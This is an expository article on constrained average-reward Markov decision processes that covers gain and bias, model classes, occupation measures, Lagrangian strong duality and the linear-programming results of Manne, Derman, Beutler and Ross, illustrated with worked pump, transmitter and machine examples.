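# Strong duality and the form of optimal policies in constrained average-reward Markov decision processes

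## Long-run averages, constraints and duality: the concepts needed

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The agent tries to maximize its long-run average reward while keeping a second long-run average, such as an accident rate, within a limit. The version without a limit came out of operations research in the 1950s. In a typical constrained problem, taken from Yu, Bae and Lee's *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a wireless transmitter should use as little power as possible while keeping its average delay below a bound. CMDPs are also used in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must respect safety limits while it learns by trial and error. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) lists driving, robotics, healthcare and language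 models among the applications.

A common way to handle the limit is to build it into the objective. The agent receives a bonus proportional to any margin it keeps and a penalty proportional to any overshoot, both at the same rate, and maximises the total. Strong duality is the claim that, at the best rate, the optimal value of this simpler problem equals that of the constrained problem. Whether it holds depends on how the model's states connect. It follows from linear programming for well-connected models, but a proof for the much broader class of weakly communicating models appeared only in May 2026.

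### Gain, bias and span

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ and a reward $r(s,a)$, here between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$.

Suppose a pump's state is its wear, from 0 to 500. At each step the operator either runs the pump or overhauls it. Running it earns 1 and adds one unit of wear, up to 500. Overhauling it earns nothing and returns the wear to 0. At wear 500 the pump leaks, but running it still earns 1.

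A stationary policy $\pi$ is a fixed rule that chooses actions based only on the current state. It may be randomised, in which case $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. "Overhaul at wear 499, otherwise run" is a stationary policy, but "overhaul if the last overhaul was more than a year ago" is one only if the state includes the date. In an MDP without constraints, some deterministic stationary policy always does at least as well as every policy that uses the whole history, as Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) recall in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*.

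The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step from a start state $s$:

$$J_r^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_1=s\Big].$$

Always running the pump has gain 1. Overhauling at wear 499 has gain 499/500, since one step in every 500 earns nothing.

Gain ignores everything that happens in any finite stretch of time, and the bias puts back what it leaves out. It is the total advantage over the gain that a start state confers:

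$$v_r^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{t} \big(r(s_k,a_k) - J_r^{\pi}(s_k)\big)\,\Big|\, s_1=s\Big].$$

The outer average is there because the inner sum may oscillate for ever. Consider three states under a fixed policy, connected as

A → B ⇄ C,

where only C pays, and pays 1. The chain ends up alternating between B and C, so the gain is 1/2 from every start. Starting in C, the running surplus over the gain goes 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 and so on, with average 1/4. Starting in B it goes −1/2, 0, −1/2, 0, with average −1/4. Starting in A adds one more unpaid step, which brings the bias to −3/4. The span is the largest bias minus the smallest, here 1/4 − (−3/4) = 1. So a bad start costs one unit of reward in total, however long the process runs. Spans reappear wherever somebody has to learn a model from a finite number of steps.

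### The constraint

A CMDP adds a second function $g(s,a)$ and a threshold $b$. The problem, from a given start state $s_1$, is

$$\sup_{\pi} \; J_r^{\pi}(s_1) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_g^{\pi}(s_1) \ge b,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over stationary policies and $J_g^\pi$ is the gain of $g$. The supremum, the least upper bound, stands in place of a maximum because a best policy need not exist. Write $J_r^*$ for its value.

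Engineers more often start from a cost and a safety budget, an upper limit $c$ on the long-run average cost. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) set up the problem this way in *ACPO*, with a separate limit for each of several costs. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, setting $g = 1 - \text{cost}$ and $b = 1 - c$ makes this limit equivalent to requiring that the average of $g$ be at least $b$, because the average of $g$ is one minus the average cost. For the pump, let the cost be 1 on every step spent at wear 500 and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.05. Then $g$ is 1 whenever the pump is tight, and $b = 0.95$. Always running now exceeds the limit by a wide margin, because from some point on the pump leaks on every step. Overhauling at wear 499 keeps the average cost well below the limit.

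A bound on an average of this kind does not limit the cost in any one hour, and any finite run of bad steps at the beginning leaves the average unchanged. The average is also an expectation over random outcomes, which matters for the model classes below.

### Averages against discounting

Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\beta^t$ as much as one now, where the discount factor $\beta$ is below 1. (Many authors write $\gamma$ for the discount factor, but here $\gamma$ is the Slater margin defined later.) As Zhang and Ross (2021) explain in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, some tasks, such as a game of Go, break up into episodes, and one can add up the reward in each. A queue or a walking robot has no natural end, so its total reward is typically infinite, and discounting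 makes it finite. But discounting also introduces a bias towards the near term. Dividing by time rather than discounting removes that bias. Wan and colleagues cite uses of the average criterion in airline revenue management, mobile health and recommender systems.

How serious the bias is depends on the setting. In a finite model that can be solved exactly, a 1962 theorem of Blackwell's, which Zhang and Ross recall, shows that a policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average once $\beta$ is close enough to 1. But problems with $\beta$ near 1 are harder to solve, and current deep-learning algorithms tend to fail on them. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that when the agent can represent only some policies, as with a neural network, discounting in a continuing task does not define which of those policies is best.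 *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats this criticism and adds that discounted solutions are sensitive to the distribution of start states. Neither criticism applies to a small model with a fixed start state, where discounting is well defined.

With a constraint, though, discounting causes trouble even in small models. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounted costs favour policies that are safe in the short term only. The pump shows how. Start it new and always run it: the first 500 steps cost nothing and every later step costs 1. Scaled so that a constant cost of 1 comes out as 1, the discounted cost is

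$$(1-\beta)\sum_{t=500}^{\infty}\beta^t = \beta^{500},$$

which for $\beta = 0.99$ is about 0.0066. That is well inside the budget of 0.05, while the long-run average cost is 1. Since always running also earns the most that anybody can earn, it is the *optimal* policy of the discounted problem with the discounted budget, and the pump leaks for ever.

A policy can also satisfy the average-cost constraint but violate the discounted one. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in each of its first ten steps and none afterwards has an average cost of zero but a discounted cost of about 0.096, which exceeds the discounted budget.

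Raising $\beta$ solves this problem for any one fixed policy, because the scaled discounted cost converges to the average cost as $\beta$ tends to 1. At $\beta = 0.995$, for example, the leaking pump's scaled discounted cost is 0.08, which exceeds the budget. But a policy class contains infinitely many randomised policies, and no single $\beta$ works for them all. Suppose the agent starts in a safe state, moves with probability $\varepsilon$ per step to a state with cost 1 per step, and then stays there. The average cost is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$. The scaled discounted cost is $\beta\varepsilon/(1-\beta+\beta\varepsilon)$, which tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does; at $\beta = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ it is about 0.01. So for every $\beta < 1$, some policy satisfies the discounted constraint but has an average cost of 1, which is why a limit on the long-run rate has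 to be imposed on the average cost itself.

### Recurrent classes and four kinds of model

Under a fixed stationary policy, the state follows a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there is certain to return, and transient if the chain has a positive chance of never returning. In the diagram A → B ⇄ C above, A is transient and B and C are recurrent. B and C form a recurrent class, a set that the chain never leaves once inside and whose states it keeps revisiting. A finite chain always ends up in some recurrent class, so the gain depends only on the probability of reaching each class.

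Another small chain has two of them:

↻ B ← A → C ↻

Suppose a chain starts in state A, jumps to C with probability 0.05 and to B otherwise, and then stays there. C incurs a cost of 1 on every step and B incurs none. The expected average cost from A is 0.05, so this policy meets a budget of 0.05 exactly. But an individual run has an average cost of 0 with probability 0.95 and an average cost of 1, well over the budget, with probability 0.05. Runs cannot differ in this way when the chain has a single recurrent class, because they all have the same long-run average with probability one.

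The classification of MDPs asks what chains the policies can produce. In order of generality:

An MDP is **ergodic** if every stationary policy gives a chain whose states form one recurrent class and which is aperiodic (it has no fixed cycle). An example is a street vendor who decides each morning what to stock, where the state is the weather. Her choices don't affect the weather, and any weather may follow any other.

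A Markov decision process is **unichain** if every deterministic stationary policy gives exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. An example is a shop that reorders milk every evening and whose customers may empty the shelf on any day. The empty shelf keeps recurring under any reordering rule, so there is only one recurrent class, and it contains the empty shelf. If the rule never stocks more than ten crates, stock levels above ten crates are transient.

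A model is **weakly communicating** if some stationary policy makes one set of states a single recurrent class and all other states are transient under every policy. Within that set, the agent can get from any state to any other, but a policy need not make it do so. The pump model is weakly communicating but not unichain. Under the rule "overhaul at wear 100, otherwise run", a pump that starts new cycles between 0 and 100 for ever, but a second-hand pump that starts at wear 300 runs on to 500 and stays there, so this policy has two recurrent classes. The two classes are still connected, because another policy would overhaul the leaking pump. Adding a state for the pump in its crate before first use would keep the model weakly communicating, since that state would be transient under every policy.

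The **multichain** model is the general case, with no restriction, so a policy may have several recurrent classes, and the process cannot move from one to another. For example, a farmer sells either her orchard or her pasture, cannot buy it back, and works what remains forever.

Each class contains the one before it. The step from unichain to weakly communicating changes what one can check and what one can learn. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proved that deciding whether some policy produces two or more recurrent classes is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. He encodes 3-satisfiability as an MDP in which a policy with two separate recurrent classes corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The weakly communicating condition is easy to check, as Platzman (1977) noted when introducing it under the name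 "simply connected".

Whether a model is weakly communicating can be tested with the chain of any policy that gives every action positive probability in every state. The model is weakly communicating if that chain has a single recurrent class and, as Wan and colleagues add, its transient states are also transient under every other policy. The second condition is needed because a state can be transient under the random policy but recurrent under another. Suppose a tenant can, each month, either keep a flat or give it up for good. If he chooses at random, he will eventually leave, so the flat is transient. The policy "stay" makes it recurrent, and the model is multichain. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that all policies that give every action positive probability classify the states in the same way, and that only policies that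 rule out some action can split this recurrent class into several.

The main benefit of weak communication is that the best achievable gain does not depend on the start state, as Platzman showed. Tsitsiklis argues that this condition is close to necessary. If two groups of states cannot reach each other, the problem splits into two separate problems, and their optimal averages agree only by coincidence. His precise result is that the optimal average is the same from all states, for all costs except perhaps a set of volume zero, if and only if the model is weakly communicating.

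Weakly communicating models are also the most general class in which an algorithm can be guaranteed to find an optimal policy from one uninterrupted stream of experience, according to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022), which credits the observation to Bartlett and Tewari. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an example outside this class in which the decisive state comes up only once, whatever the agent does, so the agent, like our farmer, has no chance to learn from a mistake. In a weakly communicating model, a choice that comes up only once cannot matter in this way, because the agent can still reach every state that matters to the long-run average.

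The unichain condition still matters when there are constraints. Tsitsiklis points out that it guarantees an optimal stationary policy for the constrained problem, and that this guarantee is lost when the condition fails.

### Occupation measures

The gain is a nonlinear function of the policy's action probabilities. Always running the pump gives an average cost of 1, and always overhauling it gives 0. Choosing between the two with a fair coin at each step gives an average cost of $2^{-500}$ rather than 1/2, because the pump leaks only after the coin has chosen to run it 500 times in a row.

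The awkwardness disappears if one describes a policy by what it does in the long run. The occupation measure $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run expected fraction of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$q^{\pi}(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\,\Big|\,s_1\Big].$$

For a stationary policy in a finite model this limit always exists. It may depend on $s_1$, as the second-hand pump shows. Now the reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs $(s,a)$ of $r(s,a)$ times the indicator that the agent is at that pair. Put this into the definition of the gain, exchange the finite sum with the limit, and out comes

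$$J_r^{\pi}(s_1) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,q^{\pi}(s,a) = r^\top q^{\pi},$$

and in the same way $J_g^\pi(s_1) = g^\top q^\pi$. Gain is linear in $q$. A policy whose $q$ lies halfway between those of two others has exactly the average of their gains.

The constrained problem then reads: maximise $r^\top q$ subject to $g^\top q \ge b$, over the achievable set, that is, all $q$ that stationary policies can produce from $s_1$. Objective and constraint are as simple as they could be, and whatever difficulty remains sits in the shape of that set. Every achievable $q$ is non-negative, sums to one and balances the flow at each state, meaning that the agent arrives there as often as it leaves:

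$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} q(s',a')\,P(s|s',a') \quad\text{for every } s.$$

The set $\mathcal P$ of all $q$ that satisfy these conditions is the flow polytope, a convex set with flat sides over which the constrained problem becomes a linear programme. In a unichain model, stationary policies achieve every point in $\mathcal P$. In a weakly communicating model, they may miss some points, and the set they achieve may not be convex.

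### The price and what it buys

The Lagrangian attaches a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the dual variable, to the constraint:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r^{\pi}(s_1) + \lambda\,\big(J_g^{\pi}(s_1) - b\big).$$

The Lagrangian $\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$ adds to a policy's average reward when the policy satisfies the constraint with slack and subtracts from it when the policy violates the constraint, but it doesn't exclude any policy. The dual function is the supremum of the Lagrangian over stationary policies for a given $\lambda$, $D(\lambda) = \sup_\pi \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$, and the dual problem is to minimize $D(\lambda)$ over $\lambda \ge 0$.

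Half of the relation between the two problems holds in every model. If $\pi$ meets the constraint and $\lambda \ge 0$, then

$$J_r^{\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; J_r^{\pi}(s_1) + \lambda\big(J_g^{\pi}(s_1)-b\big) \;\le\; D(\lambda);$$

$$\text{taking the best } \pi \text{ on the left and the best } \lambda \text{ on the right,}\quad J_r^* \le \inf_{\lambda\ge0} D(\lambda).$$

Weak duality means that for every multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on $J_r^*$, the best average reward achievable under the constraints. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds is exact, so $J_r^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda)$. Any difference between the two sides is called the duality gap.

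A transmitter with a single state illustrates strong duality. High power has reward 1 and cost 1, low power has reward 0.4 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.25, so $b = 0.75$. A policy that uses high power with probability $p$ has average reward $0.4 + 0.6p$ and must keep $p \le 0.25$, so the constrained optimum is 0.55. In the dual problem, high power is worth $1 - 0.75\lambda$ and low power is worth $0.4 + 0.25\lambda$. $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of the two. It is smallest where the lines cross, at $\lambda = 0.6$, and its value there is also 0.55, so there is no duality gap. This $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the best reward changes with the budget. Tightening the budget from 0.25 to 0.24 lowers the best reward by $0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.006$.

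Suppose the transmitter may not randomise. The only deterministic policy within budget is low power, which earns 0.4. The dual function is unchanged, because one of the two deterministic policies was already optimal for each value of the multiplier. Its minimum is still 0.55, so the duality gap is 0.15. Strong duality therefore depends on whether the allowed policies can mix their behaviour finely enough to use up the budget. A coin toss is enough when there is one state, but it may not be when there are several recurrent classes. As the pump showed, tossing a coin between two policies at every step can give long-run averages quite unlike a mixture of the two policies' own averages.

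Proofs and algorithms often assume the Slater condition, that some policy $\bar\pi$ meets the constraint with a margin: $J_g^{\bar\pi}(s_1) \ge b + \gamma$ with $\gamma > 0$. This condition bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$. If strong duality holds, then $J_r^* = D(\lambda^*) \ge J_r^{\bar\pi}(s_1) + \lambda^*\gamma$, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\lambda^* \le 1/\gamma$. For the transmitter, the low-power policy has a margin of 0.25, so the bound is 4, and the optimal multiplier is 0.6. The duality paper by Yu and colleagues uses the condition only to bound the multiplier for the learning algorithm, and its strong duality theorem does not require it.

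Strong duality lets us find the constrained optimum by solving ordinary MDPs. Dynamic programming, the standard method for ordinary MDPs, chooses in each state the action with the best immediate reward plus future value. This fails under a constraint, because the action that looks best may exhaust the budget. For a fixed $\lambda$, however, the Lagrangian is the gain of the single reward $r + \lambda(g - b)$, so maximizing it is an unconstrained MDP problem. It has a deterministic optimal policy, and every standard method applies. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and each contributes one straight line in $\lambda$. $D$ is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex and has no false minima. We can therefore search for the constrained optimum by adjusting $\lambda$, one number per constraint, and solving an ordinary MDP at each trial value.

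The search finds the optimal value, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it. When the multiplier is 0.6, high power, low power and every mixture of the two are equally good for the transmitter. But high power alone exceeds the budget, low power alone leaves some of it unused, and only one mixture, using high power a quarter of the time, is optimal under the constraint.

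## The linear programme and its policies when every policy has one recurrent class, 1960 to 1989

In a unichain model, where every policy has a single recurrent class, linear programming finds the optimal mixture of actions without a search over Lagrange multipliers. The method is nearly as old as the Markov decision process.

### From stock levels to a linear programme

In the late 1950s the usual tool for sequential decisions was Bellman's functional equation, which assigns a value to every state. Manne (1960), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, instead optimised over the joint probabilities $x_{ij}$ that the state is $i$ and the decision is $j$. These are the occupation measure $q(s,a)$ under another name. His example was inventory control, where a firm decides how much to order after looking at its stock. He had already circulated the idea in a discussion paper, *Linear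 Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959). Manne thought the technique might be an efficient alternative to Bellman's, and found the link between linear programming and sequential decisions interesting whether or not it saved any computing. According to *Derman's book as inspiration*, a survey by Kallenberg (2013), who later extended the method, de Ghellinck published a similar formulation in the same year, and d'Epenoux one for discounted rewards.

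The long-run average of $g$ is linear in Manne's unknowns $q$, just as the gain is, so a limit on it adds only one linear inequality to the programme. Cyrus Derman saw early that this was useful. Derman (1962) showed for several control problems that the optimal rules lie in a restricted class and that linear programmes find them. In *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, Derman (1963) looked for the rule that makes equipment last longest between replacements while keeping the probability of failure within bounds. His 1970 book has a chapter on constraints, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point of the subject. Yu and colleagues cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the unichain theory.

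With one constraint, the programme is

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\ r^\top q\quad\text{subject to}\quad g^\top q\ge b,$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the flow polytope, the set of non-negative $q$ that sum to one and balance the flow at every state. A model with 20 states and 3 actions in each has 60 unknowns, against about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

### A machine with a limit on breakdowns

Suppose a machine is either Good or Broken. When it is Good, the operator can run it hard, which earns 1 and breaks it with probability 0.5, or gently, which earns 0.6 and breaks it with probability 0.1. A broken machine needs one step of repair, which earns nothing and always works. The machine can be broken at most 20% of the time, so $g$ is 1 in Good and 0 in Broken, and $b=0.8$.

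If the operator always runs the machine hard, it spends on average one step in Broken for every two in Good. It is then broken a third of the time, which exceeds the limit, and the gain is 2/3. If he always runs it gently, it spends one step in Broken for every ten in Good. It is then broken 1/11 of the time, which is less than half the limit, and the gain is $0.6\times 10/11=6/11$, or about 0.545.

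Write $x$ for the fraction of time spent running hard, $y$ for running gently and $z$ for repair. The balance equations for the two states reduce to the same equation, and the programme becomes

$$\max\ x+0.6y\quad\text{subject to}\quad z=0.5x+0.1y,\quad x+y+z=1,\quad z\le 0.2,\quad x,y,z\ge 0.$$

The two equations leave one degree of freedom. As $z$ rises from 1/11 to 1/3, the reward rises steadily from 6/11 to 2/3, so the optimum is at the largest allowed value, $z=0.2$. Then $x+y=0.8$ and $0.5x+0.1y=0.2$, which give $x=0.3$, $y=0.5$ and a gain of 0.6.

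To turn these fractions into a rule, divide the time spent on each action by the total time in that state:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q(s,a')}.$$

In Good, this gives probability $0.3/0.8=3/8$ for hard and $5/8$ for gentle. The machine then breaks with probability $\tfrac38\times0.5+\tfrac58\times0.1=0.25$ at each step in Good, so there is one broken step for every four good ones, which meets the limit.

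The same optimum is also a weighted average of the two deterministic policies' occupation measures, with weight 0.45 on hard, since $0.45\times\tfrac13+0.55\times\tfrac1{11}=0.2$. This weight is a share of all time, repairs included, whereas the probability of choosing hard applies only in Good. A machine that always runs hard spends less of its time in Good than one that always runs gently, so the probability of choosing hard there is smaller than 0.45. An operator who chose hard with probability 0.45 at each step in Good would break the machine with probability 0.28 each time and have it broken for $0.28/1.28\approx0.219$ of the time, which is over the limit.

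The operator could implement a literal 0.45 mixture by tossing a biased coin once, on the first day, and then running the machine hard for ever with probability 0.45 and gently for ever otherwise. The expected averages would be right, but 45 per cent of machines would be broken for a third of the time and the rest for 1/11 of the time, so no single machine would be broken for 0.2 of the time. With the 3/8 rule, every machine's long-run fraction of broken time is 0.2 with probability one. That rule is also stationary, whereas the single toss requires the operator to remember its result.

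### Why the programme loses nothing

The programme optimises over the whole polytope $\mathcal P$, but an agent can achieve only the state-action frequencies that some policy produces. Kallenberg credits Derman's 1970 book with the proof that the achievable set equals $\mathcal P$ in a unichain model. Altman's book also contains the result.

One direction needs no assumption. Over any $T$ steps, the number of times an agent enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one. This difference divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the agent's long-run fractions of time balance whatever it does.

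For the other direction, take any $q$ in $\mathcal P$, let $m(s)=\sum_a q(s,a)$ be the total time it assigns to state $s$, and define $\pi$ by the division above. Putting $q(s,a)=m(s)\,\pi(a|s)$ into the balance equations gives

$$m(s)=\sum_{s'}m(s')\,P_\pi(s|s'),\qquad P_\pi(s|s')=\sum_{a}\pi(a|s')\,P(s|s',a).$$

So $m$ is a stationary distribution of the chain under $\pi$, meaning that if the state has distribution $m$ at one step, it has distribution $m$ at every later step. A finite chain with one recurrent class has only one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run fraction of time spent in each state from every start. The agent therefore spends a long-run fraction $m(s)$ of its time in $s$ and takes action $a$ on a fraction $\pi(a|s)$ of its visits there. The fraction of time it spends in $s$ taking action $a$ is $m(s)\pi(a|s) = q(s,a)$, as required.

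If $m(s)=0$, the division is undefined, and the policy can use any action in $s$. The chain never moves from a state with positive $m$ to one with zero $m$, so the states with zero $m$ are transient and do not affect the averages.

The unichain condition covers deterministic policies, while $\pi$ may be randomised. Suppose a randomised policy had two separate recurrent classes. Choosing one of the actions it uses in each state gives a deterministic policy whose chain can't leave either class. This policy also has at least two recurrent classes, which contradicts the assumption.

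The proof depends on the stationary distribution being unique. A chain with two recurrent classes has infinitely many stationary distributions, and the policy built from $q$ may not produce the one corresponding to $q$, so the programme can fail in more general models.

It also follows that memory doesn't help in a unichain model. The long-run fractions of a policy that uses the whole history must balance too, so any reward it earns within the limit is available to a stationary policy. (If its averages never settle, the argument applies to the limits of subsequences.)

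### Strong duality from linear programming

Once the achievable set is a polytope, strong duality takes one line:

$$J_r^*=\max_{q\in\mathcal P,\ g^\top q\ge b} r^\top q=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\big[r^\top q+\lambda(g^\top q-b)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda).$$

The outer equalities hold because stationary policies achieve exactly the points of $\mathcal P$. The middle one is the duality theorem of linear programming: if a programme has an optimal solution, then some multiplier lets us move a constraint into the objective without changing the optimal value. Some policy must satisfy the constraint, but none has to satisfy it strictly.

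Duality can be applied to the balance equations as well. Each state's equation then gets a multiplier $u(s)$, the condition that $q$ sums to one gets a multiplier $v$, and the companion programme is

$$\min_{v,\,u,\,\lambda\ge0} v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v+u(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\lambda\big(g(s,a)-b\big)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,u(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, these are the inequalities of dynamic programming for the combined reward $r+\lambda(g-b)$. The smallest possible $v$ is the best gain for that reward, $D(\lambda)$, and the $u(s)$ play the part of biases. This is the relation between dynamic programming and linear programming that interested Manne. (Anyone who goes back to the older papers should know that they usually call the programme in $v$ and $u$ the primal and the one in $q$ the dual.)

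For the machine, the solution is $\lambda^*=0.5$, $v=0.6$, $u(\text{Good})=0$ and $u(\text{Broken})=-1$. With this $\lambda^*$, running hard brings $1+0.5\times0.2=1.1$, running gently brings 0.7 and a repair step brings $-0.4$. A breakdown lowers the total by one unit, because the repair step brings $-0.4$ instead of the average 0.6. Running hard immediately brings 0.4 more than running gently but raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.4, so the two actions tie.

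At $\lambda^*$, then, every rule for the Good state has the same Lagrangian value, although the rules differ a good deal in what they earn and how often the machine breaks:

| Rule in Good | Time broken | Gain | Lagrangian at $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hard | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| Hard with probability 0.45 | 0.219 | 0.609 | 0.6 |
| Hard with probability 3/8 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
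| Always gentle | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.6 |

As with the transmitter, both deterministic policies maximise the Lagrangian, and neither solves the constrained problem.

Changing the multiplier $\lambda$ does not help. Below 0.5, hard is the only optimal choice in Good, and above 0.5 gentle is, so the optimal policy's broken time jumps from 1/3 to 1/11. It equals 0.2 only at $\lambda=0.5$, and only through a deliberate choice among the tied policies. At $\lambda=0.49$ the dual function is about 0.6013, which overstates the true optimum by only about 0.0013, yet an ordinary solver returns "always hard", whose broken time exceeds the limit by two thirds. The same jump can cause oscillations in learning algorithms that adjust $\lambda$ step by step.

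So a nearly correct multiplier gives a nearly correct value but possibly a very bad policy. The linear programme avoids this difficulty because its solution contains the fractions of time, which determine the coin's probability.

### Beutler and Ross: one constraint, one coin

One can also find a policy by starting from the Lagrange multipliers. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had in mind communication networks and computer systems, which handle so many jobs in a short time that discounting makes little sense. They assumed a finite set of states and a compact, possibly infinite, set of actions, with rewards, costs and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action.

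Instead of the unichain condition, they assumed that some particular state is reachable from every other state under every deterministic stationary policy. This is slightly stronger, since different policies in a unichain model may have recurrent classes with no state in common. But it is easy to check with finitely many actions, unlike the unichain condition. The check starts with all states except the chosen one and repeatedly removes any state where every action has some chance of leaving the remaining set, until no more can be removed. The condition holds exactly when no state is left. For the machine, with Good as the chosen state, the check removes Broken in the first pass because repair leads to Good.

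Beutler and Ross first gave a test for optimality. Suppose that at some price $\lambda\ge0$ a stationary policy $\pi$ maximises the Lagrangian and also meets the constraint with equality. Then $\pi$ solves the constrained problem. For any other policy $\pi'$ that satisfies the constraint,

$$J_r^{\pi'}\ \le\ J_r^{\pi'}+\lambda\,(J_g^{\pi'}-b)\ \le\ J_r^{\pi}+\lambda\,(J_g^{\pi}-b)\ =\ J_r^{\pi}.$$

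In the table, only the 3/8 rule passes this test.

To find such a policy in general, they raised the Lagrange multiplier from zero. As it rises, the long-run cost of the best deterministic policies never increases. Either some multiplier gives a policy whose cost equals the limit, or the cost jumps across the limit at some multiplier $\lambda^*$. In the second case they took one optimal policy from each side of the jump, so one costs more than the limit and the other less. Both are optimal at $\lambda^*$. At every step the agent tosses a biased coin to choose which of the two policies to follow for that step. As the bias changes, the long-run cost changes continuously from above the limit to below it, so some bias makes the cost equal to the limit. The policy found in either case is the best among all policies that meet the limit, including those with memory.

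Beutler and Ross point out in a footnote that two policies can each have the best possible gain while a step-by-step mixture of them does worse. Suppose a courier earns 1 for a day's work in town and 1 for a day's drive out of town. On the drive back he earns 1 with a parcel and nothing without. The rule "stay in town, and if ever away, drive back empty" earns 1 a day, because he is never away. The rule "always drive out, and bring a parcel back" also earns 1 a day. If he tosses a fair coin between the two rules each morning, he is away on a third of his days and drives back empty on half of those, so his gain falls to 5/6. The mixture does worse because it reaches the away state, where the first rule's action is a mistake. Beutler and Ross avoid this in their proof by mixing only policies that satisfy the dynamic programming equation in every state, including states the policy never reaches.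 Both policies in the machine example satisfy it.

Under their main theorem, the coin can affect the choice of action in every state where the two policies differ, which might be hundreds of states. In a note added in proof, they report the sharper result that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

Randomising in one state is enough. We can change the actions of the policy whose average cost is below the limit into those of the policy whose average cost is above it, one state at a time. Each resulting policy uses only actions that tie at $\lambda^*$, so it maximises the Lagrangian. Either one of these policies meets the limit exactly, or two consecutive policies lie on opposite sides of it. In the second case, the two policies differ in a single state, and randomising between their actions there with a suitable probability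 meets the limit exactly.

The method needs a finite multiplier $\lambda$ at which the cost falls to the limit. One exists if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (the Slater condition). Beutler and Ross note that there may be no such multiplier when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, and they leave open how to find the best policy in that case. For example, suppose a transmitter has one state and can use any power $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $\sqrt a$, cost $a$ and a cost limit of zero. Only $a=0$ is allowed, so the optimum is 0. For $\lambda\ge 1/2$ the dual function is $1/(4\lambda)$, which approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. There is therefore no duality gap, but there is no optimal multiplier either. This cannot happen with finitely many actions, because the polytope has flat sides and the trade-off between reward and cost has a finite slope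 even at the lowest achievable cost.

### Several constraints: counting positive entries

With more than one constraint, moving along a line between two policies no longer works. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, used the linear programme to prove that in a finite unichain model with $m$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy has a degree of randomisation of at most $m$. The degree is the total number of actions the policy uses beyond one in each state, so this policy randomises in at most $m$ states. With two constraints, for example, the agent may need to randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state.

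If a linear programme of this kind has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, called a basic solution. At such a solution, the coefficient columns of the positive unknowns are linearly independent, so there are at most as many positive unknowns as linearly independent rows. To prove the result, it remains to count those rows.

Let $q$ be such a corner, and suppose it assigns positive time to $k$ states. Only the balance equations of these $k$ states matter. The others drop out, because no time is spent in their states and no positive unknown sends any flow there. The $k$ remaining equations add up to $0=0$, since whatever leaves one state arrives at another, so only $k-1$ of them are independent. Requiring $q$ to sum to one adds another independent equation, for a total of $k$, and the constraints raise the total to at most $k+m$.

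So at most $k+m$ unknowns are positive. Each of the $k$ states needs at least one positive unknown, for the action taken there, which leaves at most $m$ for additional actions. The agent can choose any single action in each transient state, so these states add no randomisation.

For the machine, $k=2$ and $m=1$, so at most three entries can be positive. Exactly three are, with values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Good has two positive entries and Broken has one, so the policy randomises only in Good.

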